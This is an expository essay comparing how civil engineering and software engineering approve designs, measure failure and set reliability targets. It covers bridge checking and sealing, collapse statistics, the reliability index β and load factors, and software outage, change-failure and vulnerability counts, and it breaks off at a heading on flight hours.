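# Safety and failure norms in civil engineering and software engineering, and what the contrast implies for software reliability

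## Why is software compared with bridges?

Civil engineers design bridges, dams, tunnels and other structures and oversee their construction. Software engineers design, write and maintain computer programs. Both make things that millions of people rely on but few of those people could inspect, and these things sometimes fail. A failure occurs when something stops doing what its makers meant it to do. Examples include a bridge collapse, an outage, in which a software service is unavailable, and a data leak, in which an accident or attack exposes stored information to people who have no right to it.

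Civil engineering and software engineering treat failure very differently. Civil engineers work under licences and legally binding design rules, and can go to prison if a structure collapses. Most software companies disclaim liability for their products, release them with defects they know about, and repair them afterwards. (A defect is a flaw in a design or program that can cause a failure but may never do so.) The usual explanations are that software failures cost the companies responsible little, that programs are quick and cheap to change, or that licensing is weak among programmers.

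### How a bridge gets approved

Washington State's transport department, WSDOT, designs many of its own highway bridges, starting from existing standards, and publishes its procedure. For the main US highway network, the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR) lists the design specifications of AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, among its standards. These specifications work as a building code, a set of legally binding technical rules for structures. The binding edition changes slowly. *Approval of the Use of Structural Design Standards* (Burrows, 2026) approved the 2024 edition on behalf of the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), but left its use optional and kept the edition already in the regulation mandatory.

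Under WSDOT's *Bridge Design Manual* (2025), the designer analyses the structure, writes down the design criteria and justifies any departure from the AASHTO rules. A second engineer, the checker, then either goes through the calculations line by line, initialling them, or works them out independently. A designer who rejects one of the checker's comments should give a reason, and the unit manager settles any dispute they cannot. The manager also reviews the plans and confirms that the check took place. The State Bridge Design Engineer confirms that the manager's review took place and examines the structure again. WSDOT ranks the aims of this checking, with public safety first and low design cost last, and the higher-ranked aim takes priority in any conflict.

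The last step is the seal, a stamp and signature by which an engineer licensed by a public authority to approve certain designs takes responsibility for a design. For bridges that span more than 20 feet, WSDOT requires a licensed structural engineer to seal nearly every sheet of the plans. Because the seal identifies the engineer responsible, a court can measure that person's work against the standard of care, the level of skill it expects of an engineer, and work below that level is negligent.

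Most of this checking happens inside the organisation that owns the bridge. The manager decides how much checking each design needs, and under FHWA guidance each state alone judges whether its quality programme is good enough. The rulebook and the engineer's licence come from outside the organisation.

Builders alter bridges during construction when they run into unexpected problems with soil, suppliers or drawings. In Washington, each revision to the plans gets a number, a written explanation and a justification, and a licensed professional must seal any change that amounts to engineering. When the work ends, engineers compare the as-built drawings with their own construction records. Oversight continues for as long as the bridge carries traffic. The inspection rules in the eCFR require each bridge's safe load to be calculated within three months of its first inspection and recalculated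 whenever a change in its condition or loads calls for it. A rule in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, provides for a registry of nationally certified inspectors and lets owners schedule routine inspections up to 48 months apart for bridges that meet specific criteria.

### How a software update gets approved

A programmer who changes a shopping site or a phone app can submit the edit as a "pull request", a proposal to merge it into the shared program. According to Wayne's *What engineering can teach (and learn from) us*, the request can automatically run tests on a dozen operating systems, check for conflicts with other people's edits and ask a co-worker for a review. Once the co-worker approves, the company can release the update the same day.

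So software does get checked, sometimes more than older kinds of engineering work. Hillel Wayne, a software developer and essayist, spoke to a chemical engineer who much prefers pull requests to the authorisation forms used by a former employer. Everybody had to sign those forms by hand, so the engineer lost a day whenever one signatory was working remotely. But Wayne is describing what good tools make possible, and a company may skip any of these checks. For most software, no law requires tests or review, no public authority has to grant permission, and the reviewer needs no licence and does not put a professional seal on the work. The main exception is software in aircraft and medical devices, where regulators examine the product as a whole.

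The larger difference comes after release, when a company that finds a defect in its app can withdraw the update or send out a patch, a change that repairs software already in use. Many defects do no harm before the patch arrives. Others cause failures only once certain conditions arise, as one did in the software of Intrado, a company that handled emergency calls in the United States. A number in the program grew too large for the space its programmers had allotted to it, and millions of people lost access to 911 for several hours. After a data leak, a patch can close the hole but cannot bring back the information that has already escaped.

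### Where the comparison came from

Software has been compared with established engineering for almost as long as the name "software engineering" has existed. In October 1968 NATO's Science Committee brought more than fifty computing specialists from eleven countries to a conference in Garmisch, Germany. According to the conference report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the organisers chose the term because it was provocative, implying that software needed the theoretical foundations and practical disciplines of older branches of engineering. Meyer (2013), in *The origin of "software engineering"*, traced the term to remarks by the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger more than two years before the conference, but could not tell whether Oettinger coined it.

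Several people at Garmisch compared software with construction. Peter Naur, one of the report's editors, thought software designers were in a similar position to architects and civil engineers, especially those who plan whole towns and industrial plants, and suggested borrowing their ideas about design. Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs ranked software production below "the more backward construction industries". Robert Graham of MIT instead compared software development with how the Wright brothers built aeroplanes. Graham said they finished the whole aeroplane, pushed it off a cliff, watched it crash and started again.

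Not everyone there thought the older model would fit software. Bridge building depends on finishing a design and then handing it to a contractor. Douglas Ross, also of MIT, called the habit of specifying a program and then building it the deadliest idea in software, because designers write the specification when they know least. Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist, could not see how design and production could be rigidly separated in software. Participants also disagreed about how bad things were. John Buxton said that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably, and another participant said that only large systems were in trouble.

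The version of the comparison most programmers know is a joke about buildings, which may have done more than the conference to spread it. The joke is that if builders worked the way programmers do, "the first woodpecker that came along would destroy civilization." Quote Investigator, a website that traces sayings, found it in print in 1975 under the name "Weinberg's Law". Its author was probably Gerald Weinberg, a computer scientist who had worked at the University of Nebraska. The joke relies on the idea that one tiny fault can bring down a whole program but supposedly not a building.

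In November 1985 the computer scientists Spector and Gifford interviewed Gerard Fox, a bridge designer with 38 years in the field and a partner in a consulting firm, about the comparison. The interview was published as *A Computer Science Perspective of Bridge Design* in Communications of the ACM in April 1986. Fox described a process much like Washington's. Every calculation sheet at his firm needed signatures from the person who made it and from a checker, who was always an engineer who had not worked on the original design. Designers generally applied a safety factor of 1.8, meaning that the structure could carry 1.8 times the expected load. That margin covered variation in loads and materials as well as mistakes in the mathematical models, which Fox thought came within 10 to 20 percent of the real structure.

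The woodpecker joke implies more confidence in bridges than Fox had. Most small bridges have spare members, so losing one beam would probably not bring them down. Some long bridges do not, because the redundancy costs too much. Connecticut's Mianus Bridge collapsed when a single pin gave way. Fox also worried that checkers tend to look at what the designer did and miss what the designer left out.

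Fox attributed most failures to designers who went beyond their experience. Nobody designing the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which fell in 1940, had considered that wind might set the deck moving until it broke. The designers of the Quebec Bridge, which killed 75 people when it fell during construction in 1907, knew that large members could buckle but did not understand buckling well enough at that size. Edward David of Bell Labs had made nearly the same point about programs at Garmisch. He said that estimates for software that resembled earlier software were often accurate to within 10 to 30 percent, while novel projects carried risks that nobody could calculate. This evidence suggests that a good part of bridges' reliability comes from repeating earlier designs, which happens less in software.

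Spector and Gifford similarly found bridge design more structured than computer work and its checking more formal than that of many software groups. But they thought bridges had fewer ways to fail, changed more slowly and were simpler to design, at least as measured by the number of people needed. Fox put the design of a very large bridge at up to 150 person-years. David had said at Garmisch that IBM's operating system OS/360 took at least 5,000, although that figure covers writing the program as well as designing it. Spector and Gifford wondered whether software design would come to resemble bridge design, with standard specifications and stronger guarantees of reliability. They relied on one engineer at one firm for their evidence about bridges and on their own knowledge of the field for software.

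### People who have done both jobs

Wayne noticed that the people arguing about whether programmers are engineers had almost never worked as any other kind of engineer. For *Are We Really Engineers?*, Wayne interviewed 17 "crossovers", people who had worked professionally for at least one year in software and at least one year in another engineering field. They had spent from a year and a half to more than fifteen years in the other field, and the interviews produced 24 hours of recordings. The civil engineers included a classic civil engineer, a mine designer and two people who had worked on oil rigs. The electrical engineers had worked on chips and in a submarine. Wayne also interviewed mechanical, chemical and industrial engineers.

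Fifteen of the 17 said that software engineering is engineering. Wayne had expected the opposite. Many added that a lot of people who write software are not doing software engineering, just as an electrician is not an electrical engineer.

Wayne's *We Are Not Special* found that most of the differences programmers cite between software and other engineering did not hold up. Six of the interviewees laughed at the idea that software is less predictable. A bridge designer can start on a foundation and then learn that the soil freezes in a way that would make it liquefy in an earthquake. Other engineers also plan everything before building less often than programmers assume. Circuit boards, for example, commonly fail on the first try and go back to the factory. A former mine designer thought software had far more checks and balances than mine design, and told stories of critical information kept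 in spreadsheets there.

Three differences between software and other engineering held up. The first is the consistency of the material. A sorting program sorts every time, while a 5,600-ohm resistor may measure anywhere from 5,320 to 5,880 ohms and will drift with heat and wear. Software does not corrode or wear out, so its failures usually come from a fault in the program or from what its designers assumed about its surroundings. The second is speed. A programmer can change a line and rerun the tests in seconds, while several interviewees remembered old jobs in which each adjustment cost about $5,000. Chemical engineering came closest to software's speed, but engineers there might spend a morning working out what went wrong overnight. The economics of fast changes are a large part of the case for repairing software after release, and are covered later.

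The remaining difference is that software tends to stay usable when it slightly misses a limit, as when a program runs a little slowly, whereas a box that is too wide does not fit through the door. One team found that a conveyor for an oil rig was a couple of inches too tall for its room, so they cut a hole in the ceiling and boxed it in on the floor above. Everyone who alters that rig will have to work around the box, whereas a programmer can usually go back and remove a clumsy fix.

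Many of the crossovers interviewed also felt they cared less about their software than about the physical things they had made. This difference in attitude may matter more for failure than any of the differences above. One crossover, who had handled the sensors the company built, seen them installed and shaken hands with the clients, thought this made the team more careful about what it promised.

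These are the impressions of 17 people, most of them in the United States or Britain and the rest in Canada and the European Union. None came from aerospace or nuclear engineering, two of the fields where failure is most serious. All of them had moved into software and none had moved out of it, and Wayne reports in *Is Software Engineering Real Engineering?* that most strongly preferred the new job. People who left civil engineering for software may well think better of software than those who stayed. The 17 were also asked what kind of work software is, and a field can be engineering and still produce unreliable things.

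### How typical bridges are

Wayne's interviews give a good reason to be cautious about using bridges as the yardstick, because much of engineering is low-stakes. One mechanical engineer pointed out that a cabinet for a Bluetooth speaker and the landing gear of a Boeing 737 call for some of the same tools but a very different approach. Another worked on a medical device whose biggest obstacle was its handle, a bent wire with plastic moulded around it, which took three months. About half of the engineers Wayne interviewed had no licence, and in the United States the engineers who work under the person who signs the plans often have none either.

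Comparing an ordinary app with a highway bridge therefore mixes two questions: how software differs from engineering, and how ordinary products differ from dangerous ones. A closer comparison pairs the emergency-call system with the bridge and the shopping app with the speaker. The second pairing is still imperfect, because the speaker's maker can face strict liability, which has nothing to do with licences. If a defective speaker catches fire and burns its owner, the manufacturer can be liable for the harm without proof that anyone was careless.

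## How often do bridges fail, and how often does software?

Programmers who cite bridges as a model for software usually assume that bridges fail far less often than programs do. Engineers can roughly estimate how often bridges collapse, but none of the many figures the software industry publishes measures the same kind of event.

### How many bridges collapse

The United States has no complete national record of bridge collapses. The closest substitute is a database that New York State's transport department started in 1990, after the Schoharie Creek Bridge collapsed in 1987. *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data* (Wirkijowski and Moon, 2020) describes how the department compiles it. Every four years, the department sends the other states a questionnaire asking where each collapsed bridge stood, when it opened, when it fell and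 why. The database includes both total collapses, which leave no lane passable, and partial collapses, which endanger people on or under the bridge. Answering is voluntary, and many states don't reply. More than once, a state has reported no new collapses when published work showed that there had been some.

Because of these gaps, Cook, Barr and Halling (2013) used the data to model a national rate in *Bridge Failure Rate*, and estimated about one collapse a year for every 4,700 US bridges. In 2014 Cook put the expected number of US collapses at 128 a year, with a range of 87 to 222. The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) quotes those figures in *Bridge Failure*.

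*A Study of U.S. Bridge Failures (1980-2012)*, by Lee, Mohan and colleagues (2013), lists 1,062 US failures over 33 years, about 32 a year. That is a quarter of Cook's estimate, so if Cook is right, roughly three in four collapses are missing from the records researchers can search. This is plausible, because many collapses happen on quiet roads and hurt nobody.

*Bridges* (2025), a chapter of the American Society of Civil Engineers' Infrastructure Report Card, lists 623,218 bridges in the United States. At one collapse per 4,700 bridges a year, about 133 would collapse annually, close to Cook's 128. The two figures are close because the number of bridges has changed little since Cook's study, so the match does not test the rate itself.

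Since 2007, new US highway bridges have had to be designed to last at least 75 years. At Cook's rate of one collapse a year for every 4,700 bridges, a bridge has about a 1.6 percent chance of collapsing within 75 years. Cook's range for the annual number of collapses would put that chance between about 1.1 and 2.7 percent.

This calculation assumes the risk is the same every year. Cook and colleagues found that collapses caused by water, the largest group, do not depend on a bridge's age, which supports the assumption for that group. But collapses from overloading tend to come late in a bridge's life. Bridges may also have to stay in use longer than 75 years. States replaced about 4,927 bridges a year between 2014 and 2023. At that pace, bridges built today would have to last 126 years, according to the Infrastructure Report Card. Over 126 years, the chance of collapse rises to about 2.6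 percent.

Montalvo, Cook and Keeney (2019) found in *Retrospective Analysis of Hydraulic Bridge Collapse* that water brings down about one bridge in 8,500 each year and causes 55 percent of collapses. Those figures imply an overall rate of about one in 4,700, which is similar to Cook's earlier estimate but not independent confirmation of it, since Cook worked on both studies. A Swiss study of structures in general, Proske's *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (2023), gives a lower rate, with a median of 1.17 observed collapses a year per 10,000 bridges, or one in 8,500 for all causes. At that rate, the United States would have about 73 collapses a year, below the bottom of Cook's range, and a bridge would have about a 0.9 percent risk of collapse over 75 years.

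Cook and Proske also disagree about the trend. Cook and colleagues found no sign that changes in design rules or maintenance regulations had significantly lowered the collapse rate, or that bridges from any one period were more likely to fall. Proske argues that collapses have become rarer over decades and centuries, and extrapolates to a nearly fivefold drop per century. Lee and colleagues counted 379 failures in the 1980s, 419 in the 1990s and 257 from 2000 to 2012, which seems to support Proske's view. But the 1990s included the great floods of 1993, and a fall in voluntary reporting would produce the same pattern.

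Bridge failure rates are also not typical of civil engineering. Proske puts the annual failure rate at about one in 300,000 for buildings, leaving out collapses in individual earthquakes, and about one in 1,200 for retaining walls.

### What brings bridges down

Moving water is the main cause of bridge collapse. Floods can push a bridge off its supports, and fast currents can wash away the soil around its foundations, a process called scour. Lee and colleagues attributed 47 percent of their cases to flood and scour. Collisions, which also caused the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, accounted for 15 percent, and overloading for 13 percent. Faults in design, construction, materials and maintenance together made up 11 percent.

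Design error alone accounted for 21 of the 1,062 cases, or 2 percent. Thirteen of those bridges fell while in service, and all 13 dated from before 1980. One was the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, designed in 1964, whose collapse in 2007 killed 13 people. Its designers made the gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the beams of the frame, too weak for the load. If 2 percent of collapses come from design error, at Cook's rate a design error brings down about one bridge in 240,000 each year.

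The true share of bridge failures caused by design error is probably higher. Lee and colleagues warn that tracing a collapse to faulty design usually takes a detailed forensic investigation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reviewed ten earlier investigations in *Causes and statistical characteristics of bridge failures* (2022) and listed design error among the five leading causes, which together account for more than 70 percent of failures. The categories also overlap. Proske notes that a bridge's original design matters more than its later condition for surviving some natural hazards. If a designer sets a foundation too shallow and a flood undermines it, researchers will probably list the cause as flood.

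Inspectors often know that a bridge is in trouble before it falls. *Observations and Trends among Collapsed Bridges in New York State* (Cook and Barr, 2017) found that 46 percent of collapsed bridges were already rated "structurally deficient". About one in 1,200 bridges with that rating collapsed each year, roughly four times the national average. Inspectors are worse at spotting danger from water. Wirkijowski and Moon traced the earlier ratings of 125 bridges that water had brought down in three states. Inspectors had rated only 18 percent of them as critically exposed to scour and had put 25 percent in the safest category.

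### What the software industry counts

Nobody keeps an inventory of all the software in use, so there is no software figure comparable to one collapse per 4,700 bridges. Companies and researchers measure narrower things instead.

Companies usually express the reliability of an online service as its availability, the share of time that it works. A service with 99 percent availability is down for more than three and a half days a year, one with 99.9 percent for about 8.8 hours, and one with 99.99 percent for about 53 minutes. The percentage does not show how the downtime is spread. A service that loses one working day in a year and a service that fails for a minute more than 500 times can both have 99.9 percent availability. Companies usually measure their own availability and may leave out planned maintenance.

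The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, publishes one of the best-known counts of outages. According to its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026), outages per data centre have fallen for five years in a row, though more slowly in the latest year. The institute gathers its data from surveys of operators, its own members and partners, and news and social media reports (*Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026*, 2026). The count includes power cuts, network faults and fires, so many of the outages have nothing to do with software defects. Fewer outages per site need not mean fewer people affected, because the number of sites is growing.

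The change failure rate, the share of software releases that cause a failure needing repair, is a measure closer to programmers' own work. DORA, a research programme at Google, collects it by survey, and nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered the latest one, according to Harvey and DeBellis (2025) in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*. In the 2024 edition, the best-performing group of teams reported a rate of about 5 percent and the worst about 40 percent. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, uses an industry benchmark of 4 percent in its *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report*. DX also reports that many organisations' rates now swing by three percentage points in either direction, and that AI tools have amplified the swings.

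Even at a failure rate of 4 percent, a team that releases an update every working day will cause about ten failures a year, most of them probably small. The team also decides for itself what counts as a failure, so a careful team that logs every minor fault can look worse than a careless one. Automated records avoid some of that problem, but they often measure failed builds and tests instead of failed releases. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), for example, is based on more than 28 million runs of the automated builds and tests that the company runs for software teams. A failed run usually means that a defect was caught before release, so it is more like a checker's correction to a bridge calculation than a collapse.

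Security researchers count vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker could exploit. The CVE Program, a public catalogue funded by the US government, gives each reported vulnerability a number. It published about 40,000 in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025. The rise does not show that programs are getting worse, because the total depends on how hard software companies, researchers and other organisations look for vulnerabilities and which ones they choose to report. In February 2024, for example, the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs most web servers, began assigning their own CVE numbers. They gave one to almost any repair that might affect security, which added thousands of entries.

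Counts of data leaks depend on what organisations disclose. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, used breach notices and other public reports to count about 3,150 cases in the United States in 2024 and about 3,300 in 2025. The telecoms company Verizon's 2025 report covered 12,195 confirmed breaches that it and its partners had handled around the world in a single year. In about a fifth, the attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability. Others began with stolen passwords or employees' mistakes, so the number of leaks doesn't show how many programs are defective either.

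### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Bridge researchers count only events in which part of a bridge gives way dangerously, whereas a software team may count a button that stops working. According to the Infrastructure Report Card, 6.8 percent of US bridges, about 42,000, are in poor condition, and 63,085 have weight limits because heavier vehicles cannot safely cross. A software team would probably count a weight limit as a failure, since the bridge can no longer carry some of its traffic. By that standard, about one US bridge in ten is failing now, and the owners knowingly keep these bridges open.

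The result also depends on the unit of exposure. Americans make about 4.9 billion vehicle trips across bridges every day, so at Cook's rate there is about one collapse for every 13 billion crossings. An online service that fails on one request in a thousand is far less reliable by this measure. The gap is much smaller when measured by availability. If every collapse closed a crossing for two years, then at one collapse a year per 4,700 bridges, the average bridge would lose about 3.7 hours a year to collapses, which is an availability of 99.96 percent. Many online services do better. This estimate leaves out planned closures, and availability measures only lost time, not the injuries a collapse can cause.

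Copies of a program can also fail together, which bridges rarely do. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once. An annual average for software would not show that these crashes happened together. An average suits bridges better because they differ in design, site and age, although an earthquake or a flood can still bring down dozens.

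Most software failures never reach any public record. US states require companies to notify people about leaks of certain personal information, and American phone companies have to report large outages to the federal regulator. But a shop whose checkout page stops working for an hour usually doesn't have to tell anyone. Many bridge collapses also go unrecorded, but researchers can use the total number of bridges to estimate how many.

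Disabling failures caused by the maker's own mistakes are much rarer for bridges than for ordinary software. A design error brings down about one bridge in 240,000 a year. Even if the true rate is ten times higher, it is far below the several failures a year that a good software team can expect from its own releases. This does not mean that software does more harm, because most of those failures are minor and a team can often repair them within hours.

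### Hoare's case for reliable software

Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, spent much of his career on methods for proving mathematically that programs are correct. In his 1996 paper *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, he conceded that the disaster he and others had feared had not happened. He roughly estimated that professionally written programs reach customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors. Yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on programs at least that large, even as their makers changed the programs thousands of times a year.

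Hoare also cited the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's research on fatal accidents involving computers. By Hoare's account, software errors caused only about ten of several thousand deaths, and most of those ten involved machines that gave cancer patients the wrong dose of radiation.

Hoare's explanation was that programmers had relied little on proof and had adopted the habits of other engineers. They reviewed one another's designs, ran large numbers of tests, and fixed errors found once a product was in wide use. They also over-engineered, for instance by making a program check its own data for corruption and repair it. Hoare likened this to other engineers' margins, such as the safety factor in bridge design.

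Hoare's argument depends on the difference between a defect and a failure. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of the defects that customers had found in the company's large programs. About a third were so obscure that a single installation would run into each one only once in about 5,000 years. A small share of the defects caused most of the failures. A company can therefore make a program much more reliable by repairing the defects its customers encounter, even if it leaves most defects in place.

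Some later evidence supports Hoare. The Uptime Institute has reported falling outage rates, which fits the idea that operators can make systems more dependable through practice and testing. In a 2009 retrospective, Hoare said he had been badly wrong to expect testing to become ineffective as programs grew.

The record of deaths caused by software supports Hoare's view less than it did in 1996. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from a faulty sensor. The programmers had largely written what the design called for. A fair comparison should still count the mistake as a design error in the software, as bridge engineers would count a similar mistake in a bridge, although someone following Hoare's distinction might blame the design and not the program.

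Attackers are a bigger problem for the argument. Adams's figures describe customers who come across errors by accident, but attackers look for obscure errors on purpose and can trigger them on thousands of computers in a day. When Hoare's paper appeared, far fewer programs were reachable over the internet, and a defect that no ordinary customer would meet in 5,000 years was close to harmless. Such a defect can now lead to a data leak. Even so, attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 250 vulnerabilities to its list of those it knows attackers have exploited, while the CVE Program published about 48,000.

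## How does each field decide how safe is safe enough?

Because no engineer can promise that a bridge will never fall, the committees that write building codes choose a chance of failure they will accept and set the strength designers must provide to meet it. Software engineers have no common method like this. Aircraft makers aim for a chance of failure close to the one for bridges but cannot test whether a program achieves it. Companies that run online services decide in advance how much failure to allow.

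### Load and strength as random quantities

Engineers traditionally leave a margin with a safety factor, such as the 1.8 that Gerard Fox's firm used. In the older American rules, the factors for steel were 1.82 for members in tension and 2.12 for members in compression, according to *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), a guide for designers at California's transport department (Caltrans). Engineers arrived at such numbers mainly through experience and judgement.

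A safety factor leaves out how much loads and strengths vary. Beams from the same mill differ slightly in strength. Engineers can calculate a bridge's own weight closely, but can only estimate the heaviest traffic it will carry in 75 years. The rules that AASHTO introduced in 1994 are therefore based on a model that treats load and strength as random quantities. Each has an average and a standard deviation, a measure of how far individual values typically lie from the average. In this model, the structure fails if the load exceeds the strength.

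The reliability index, written β, measures how far apart the two are:

β = (average strength − average load) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the strength and σ₂ that of the load. If the two vary independently, the square root is the standard deviation of the margin between them. The structure fails when this margin falls below zero, so a β of 3 means the average margin is three standard deviations above failure. If strength and load are both normally distributed, the chance of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its average.

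For example, a beam with an average strength of 600 and a standard deviation of 60, under an average load of 300 with a standard deviation of 50, has a safety factor of 2. The average margin is 300 and its standard deviation is √(3,600 + 2,500), or about 78, so β is about 3.8 and the chance of failure is about 6 in 100,000. If less consistent steel doubles the standard deviation of the strength to 120, the safety factor is still 2, but β drops to 2.3 and the chance of failure rises to about 1 percent, some 170 times higher. With the standard deviation still at 120, the designer would have to raise the average strength to about 800, a safety factor of 2.7, to restore the original β.

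These probabilities depend on the far ends of the distributions, where engineers have little data. For snow on roofs, engineers have to extrapolate far beyond the annual maximums on record, according to *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026). A different assumption about the shape of the distribution can greatly change the estimated probability, so β works better for comparing designs than for predicting how many will fail. Caltrans recommends it mainly for comparison.

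### From a target to a design rule

The people who write bridge design rules calculate β once and turn the result into two kinds of multiplier, so most designers never calculate it themselves. Load factors increase the loads, and resistance factors usually reduce the calculated strength. The designer checks that the reduced strength is at least as great as the increased load.

AASHTO's load factors include 1.25 for the weight of the structure, 1.50 for asphalt and utilities, and 1.75 for traffic, which is harder to predict. Suppose a beam has to support 100 units of structure, 20 of asphalt and 150 of traffic. The factored load is 125 + 30 + 262.5, or 417.5. With a resistance factor of 0.9, the beam needs a calculated strength of at least 464, about 1.7 times the unfactored load of 270. A beam that carried mostly its own weight would need a smaller ratio.

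To choose the factors, researchers gathered plans for about 200 bridges from around the United States, built 175 simulated bridges from them, and calculated the β that the older rules had produced for each. The values varied widely, but 3.5 was typical, so AASHTO adopted it as the target. The researchers then fixed the load factors and varied the resistance factors until the simulated bridges' β values clustered around 3.5. Their calculations supported a traffic factor of 1.60, which AASHTO raised to 1.75 for extra caution.

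For American bridges, "safe enough" originally meant about as safe as the bridges people were already using. That is a reasonable starting point, since the public seemed to accept those bridges, but it doesn't show whether stronger ones would have been worth the money.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, sets yearly targets in *Target Reliability* by comparing the cost of extra material with the reduction in expected loss from failure. The targets range from a β of 3.1, about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each year, where a failure would do little harm and safety is expensive, to 4.7, about one in a million, where a failure would be grave and safety is cheap. JCSS also recommends higher targets for structures that would collapse without warning, and lower ones for existing structures, because strengthening something already built usually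 costs more. When deaths make up much of the expected loss, someone has to decide how much to spend per life saved, which JCSS acknowledges is controversial.

National authorities set the target for designs under the Eurocodes, the European standards for structures. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 'Eurocode'*, lists what they should weigh, including the consequences of failure, the cost of reducing the risk and the public's aversion to failure. The usual reference value is a β of 3.8 over 50 years.

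A target is meaningful only for a stated period. AASHTO (2010) equates a β of 3.5 over a bridge's 75-year design life with 4.6 over a single year. For ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for ordinary American buildings, STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* gives a target β of 3.0, or 3 failures in 100,000 buildings a year.

| Design target | β and period | Chance of failure over the period | Chance per year |
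|---|---|---|---|
| US highway bridges | 3.5 over 75 years | 2 in 10,000 | 2.7 in a million |
| Eurocodes, reference value | 3.8 over 50 years | 0.7 in 10,000 | 1.4 in a million |
| Ordinary US buildings | 3.0 over 50 years | 13 in 10,000 | about 30 in a million |
| JCSS, most common case | 4.2 over 1 year | 0.1 in 10,000 | 10 in a million |

The target probability of failure for American buildings is nearly 20 times the one in the Eurocodes. Each committee made its own assumptions about loads and strengths, so American buildings don't necessarily fail 20 times as often. Proske's observed rate, about one failure a year for every 300,000 buildings, lies between the two targets.

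Real bridges fail much more often than their target allows. AASHTO's figure works out to one failure a year per 370,000 bridges, whereas Cook estimated one collapse a year per 4,700. Most of the gap comes from floods and collisions, which the target does not cover. But overloading alone causes 13 percent of collapses, or about one a year per 36,000 bridges, which is ten times the target rate. Many of those bridges were old, and most were designed before the target existed.

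Designs that follow the rules also vary in reliability. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 design situations with different materials and loads. The Eurocodes offer three formulas for combining loads, and the average β was 3.74 under one and about 3.5 under the other two. Under the first formula, individual values ran from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities over 50 years of about 8 in 1,000 and 3 in a million. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages generally above the target but a wide scatter, with a significant share of designs falling short.

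Much of the scatter arises because the Eurocodes apply the same load factor, 1.50, to wind, snow and the weight of people and furniture, which vary by different amounts. Köhler and colleagues calculated that separate factors, including 2.35 for snow, would roughly halve the scatter. Formichi quotes Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* against such a large change. They considered the theory open to question, saw no poor track record under the existing rules that called for urgent action, and warned that the economic effects could be far-reaching. Köhler and colleagues themselves point out that countries have used the three formulas for about 20 years without any reported rise in failures, a record that counted for more than the calculation on this question.

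### The mistakes the calculation leaves out

A β of 3.8 applies to a structure that the engineer designed correctly and the contractor built as drawn. The Eurocodes make no allowance for gross human errors, and JCSS excludes failures due to human error or ignorance from its targets. Ellingwood (1987), in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, concluded that most structural failures come from mistakes in planning, design, construction and use, not from random variation in loads and materials.

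Suppose a designer's mistake halves the average strength of the beam with a safety factor of 2, leaving it at 300. The average strength now equals the average load, so β is zero and the beam is as likely to fail as to stand. If one beam in 1,000 contains such a mistake, these mistakes cause 5 failures in every 10,000 beams, about eight times as many as random variation does. The safety factor gives more protection against smaller mistakes. A mistake that reduces the beam's average strength by a fifth raises its chance of failure to about 1 percent.

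Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, reviewed 216 publications and report that many studies attribute 60 to 90 percent of structural failures to human error. Terwel (2014), in *Structural safety*, attributes 80 to 85 percent to shortcomings in the design and construction process. Both figures are far higher than the 11 percent of American bridge failures that Lee and colleagues attribute to faults in design, construction, materials and maintenance. One reason may be that such studies cover many buildings, which, unlike bridges, are seldom undermined by rivers.

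The percentages also depend on where researchers find their cases. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014) compared 741 Dutch cases from three sources. Design errors accounted for 65 percent of the cases in a confidential reporting scheme but only 16 percent of those in a construction newspaper. The scheme received many reports of mistakes caught before any damage occurred, while newspapers mostly covered structures that had already failed. Averaged across the three sources, about 35 percent of failures began in design, 30 percent in construction and 10 percent in use or maintenance.

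Ren and colleagues also object to figures like these because construction investigators often stop once they have found someone's mistake, without asking what led to it, such as too little money for checking the design. A high percentage for human error may therefore partly reflect incomplete investigations.

It isn't clear whether such mistakes are becoming more common. Lawrence (2023), in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, credits building codes with almost eliminating building collapses in most developed countries during the 20th century. But Lawrence, a director at the engineering firm Arup, thinks design errors are now increasing, based on confidential reports and legal claims. Reports and claims could also increase because people have become more willing to report problems or sue.

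Civil engineers rely on checking to catch most of these mistakes, as Washington State's bridge designers do. JCSS's targets assume that someone supervises the design and construction, and the new version of the Eurocodes includes guidance on that supervision. Engineers also try to limit the damage from mistakes that nobody catches. In 1968 a gas explosion in one flat at Ronan Point, a London tower block, brought down a corner of the building. The Eurocodes now state that a structure should be robust, meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause disproportionate damage. Software engineers find it much harder to limit damage in this way.

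### One failure in a billion flight hours

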